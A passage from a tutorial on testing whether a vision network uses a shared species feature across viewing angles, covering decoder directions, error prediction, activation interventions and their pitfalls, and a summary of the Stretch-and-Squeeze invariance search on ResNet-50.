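If v·δ is large at all eight angles, the model's answer uses the species difference at all of them, but it might use different units at different angles. In the context-specific code from the earlier two-unit table, unit 1 carries species when the bird is side-on and unit 2 carries it when the bird faces the camera. A model that adds the two units would be right and have the same v·δ at both angles.

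The cosine is harder to interpret. With 1,000 units, a value of 0.2 would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but only 4% of the squared length of w would lie along v.

The cosine can also be low when the decoder and the model use the same signal. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, explain that a decoder may give a large weight to a voxel that carries no information itself if that voxel helps to cancel noise. Suppose unit 1 equals 1 for species A and −1 for B, plus an effect of lighting with a standard deviation of 2, and unit 2 contains only the same lighting effect. The best decoder subtracts unit 2 from unit 1 and makes no mistakes. A model that reads only unit 1 is right 69% of the time. The decoder's direction is 45 degrees from the model's, although both get all their species information from unit 1. Here δ points exactly along v, which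 is why step 3 is more reliable than step 4.

An earlier layer has no single v, because the layers between it and the final scores are non-linear. The researcher can instead calculate the gradient, which is how much a tiny change in each unit would change the final score difference. The gradient differs from image to image, so the researcher has to average it across the images at each angle.

### Predicting the model's errors

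The next check compares the decoder with the model's answers, much as the shape experiment compared correct and incorrect trials:

1. Train the decoder on the true species of some birds, then calculate its decision variable for new birds at new angles.
2. Record the model's own answer for the same images.
3. Within each species and angle, compare the decision variables of images that the model labelled correctly and incorrectly.
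4. Repeat with the model's answers shuffled among birds of the same species, keeping all of a bird's answers together.

Comparing within a species and angle matters because any two good classifiers agree on most images. If the model's mistakes fall where the decoder's decision variable is weak or has the wrong sign, the decoder's feature may contribute to the model's answer. An ordinary network takes the same time on every image, so the researcher can't use reaction times, but the gap between the model's two species scores is a reasonable replacement.

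The main rival explanation for shared errors is that some images are difficult. A badly lit gull may confuse both the decoder and the model even if they use different features. The researcher should therefore check whether a decoder trained on brightness and outline predicts the same errors equally well. A decoder that fails to predict the model's errors may still rely on information the model uses. In the two-unit lighting example, the decoder is always right, so its decision variable can't predict any of the model's mistakes, even though both depend on unit 1.

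### Changing the activations

An intervention tests cause and effect. The researcher runs the model as far as one layer, changes the activations along the decoder's direction, lets the remaining layers run, and records how the answer changes. To test whether the model uses the same direction at different angles, the researcher does the following:

1. Train the decoder on side-on birds and scale its weights to a length of 1. Call the result ŵ.
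2. Pass new birds through the model, both side-on and facing the camera.
3. Remove each bird's position along ŵ by replacing x with x − [(x − m)·ŵ]ŵ, where m is the mean activation vector at that bird's angle. Alternatively, shift the bird by replacing x with x + kŵ.
4. Measure the change in the gap between the model's two species scores, separately for each species and angle.
5. Move the same activations by the same distance along many random directions, and compare the effects.

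Repeating this with directions learned at each of the eight angles gives another 8 × 8 matrix, now of effects on the model's answers.

The two versions of step 3 can give different results. In the invented example below, the decoder's direction is unit 1. The first model has the invariant code from the earlier two-unit table and reads only unit 1. The second model has the context-specific code and adds the two units. A positive score means the model answers A.

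| Model | Change to unit 1 | Score for A, side-on | Score for A, facing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | None | 1 | 1 |
| Invariant | Removed | 0 | 0 |
| Invariant | Lowered by 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Context-specific | None | 1 | 1 |
| Context-specific | Removed | 0 | 1 |
| Context-specific | Lowered by 2 | −1 | −1 |

Removal eliminates the correct answer at both angles in the first model, but only side-on in the second. The shift changes the answer from A to B at both angles in both models. In the second model, unit 1 is always 0 for facing birds, so the shift creates a signal that never occurs in real pictures of facing birds, but the output weights still respond to it.

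This problem is worst in the last layer, where a shift of k along the direction changes the score difference by k(v·ŵ) for every image. The shift therefore can't show whether the model's use of the direction depends on angle. A shift is more useful in earlier layers, but even there it shows only that later layers can respond to the direction.

### How an intervention can mislead

Removing the decoder's direction can leave the model's answers unchanged even when the model uses the feature. In a small study, the most common reason may be a poor estimate of the direction. In the earlier example with 1,000 units, the estimated direction was about 70 degrees from the true one, so removing it would leave sin 70°, or 94%, of the distance between the species. The researcher should train a new decoder after the removal. If the new decoder still separates the species, the information is still present,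 and the unchanged answers are little evidence that the model doesn't use it.

Copies of the same information can have a similar effect. If two groups of units both encode bill length and later layers need only one of them, removing either group alone doesn't change the output. In a vision transformer, if the researcher removes species information from the class token but not from the patch tokens, the next attention step can copy it back.

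Removing a direction can also change the model's answers without removing species information. The direction that separates the species in side-on views may encode something else when the birds face the camera, such as how much of the breast is visible. Removing it could then shift the model's answers towards B for all facing birds, whether they are A or B. The researcher therefore has to compare the effects on A and B instead of just counting changed answers.

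Large changes may produce activations unlike any that real images cause, and the model may stop working. If it no longer recognises the picture as a bird, a wrong species name doesn't show that it uses the species direction. It's safer to use small changes, or to give each bird the value along ŵ that a real bird of the other species has at the same angle.

Random directions are a necessary control but a weak one. If a layer's activations vary along only a few of its many dimensions, most random directions lie almost entirely outside those few, and changes along them may not affect later layers. Almost any direction taken from real activations would then look important by comparison. Better controls are directions of the same length taken from within the dimensions the layer uses, from decoders trained on shuffled species labels, or from a decoder for an unrelated property such as background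 colour.

If removing the side-on direction reduces the gap between A and B at other angles much more than these controls do, and leaves other answers unchanged, that is good evidence that the model uses a shared species feature. If removing it affects only side-on birds, a shared decoder may have found information that the model doesn't use in the same way at every angle.

### Searching for changes that a unit tolerates

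All these checks start with images that the researcher chose. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, instead start with a unit and search for images that differ as much as possible from a reference image while keeping that unit's response similar.

Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, uses an image generator that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. The search works as follows:

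1. Find a reference image that strongly activates the chosen unit.
2. Generate a batch of pictures and pass them through the network.
3. For each picture, measure its distance from the reference in a chosen layer or in the pixels, and the change in the unit's response.
4. Keep the pictures with the best combinations of large distance and small change, use them to produce a new batch, and repeat.

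The search needs only the network's responses and not its gradients, so neuroscientists could in principle use it on real neurons.

The team first applied it to 77 output units of a ResNet-50 trained adversarially, meaning on images altered slightly to cause mistakes. Each output unit gives the score for one category, such as cups, so the search examined the model's own answers without a decoder. The resulting images were farther from the reference in pixels than two ImageNet photographs typically are from each other. They were also farther from it than its rotated, shifted or resized copies were, yet they reduced the unit's response less than the most extreme of those copies did. The responses still fell by 34% on average.

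The changes in the image depended on where the team measured distance. Maximising distance in the pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast. In a middle layer it mainly changed texture and colour, and in a late layer it tended to change viewpoint or add more copies of the object. These descriptions are approximate, but a classifier could usually identify which layer had produced an image. Its accuracy was over 80% for the adversarially trained network and nearly perfect for a standard one, compared with 33.3% by chance.

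The team then asked 25 people to sort such images into 12 categories. People recognised images from the adversarially trained network more often than those from the standard one. As the team maximised distance in later layers, images from the adversarially trained network became harder to recognise, while those from the standard network became easier. Tausani and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes a network's tolerance to pixel changes more like people's, but not its more abstract tolerances.

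A decoding test on photographs could not have found this, because an output unit may respond consistently to a gull from all eight angles and also respond to pictures that nobody would call a gull. The search is also limited, because it can find only images that the generator can produce, and it looks for extreme changes rather than a full rotation of one bird.

For two similar species, holding one unit's response steady wouldn't be enough either, because a picture could keep a high score for species A while its score for species B rose even higher. A version for gulls should hold the difference between the two scores steady, and could then check whether the images it finds differ in yaw.
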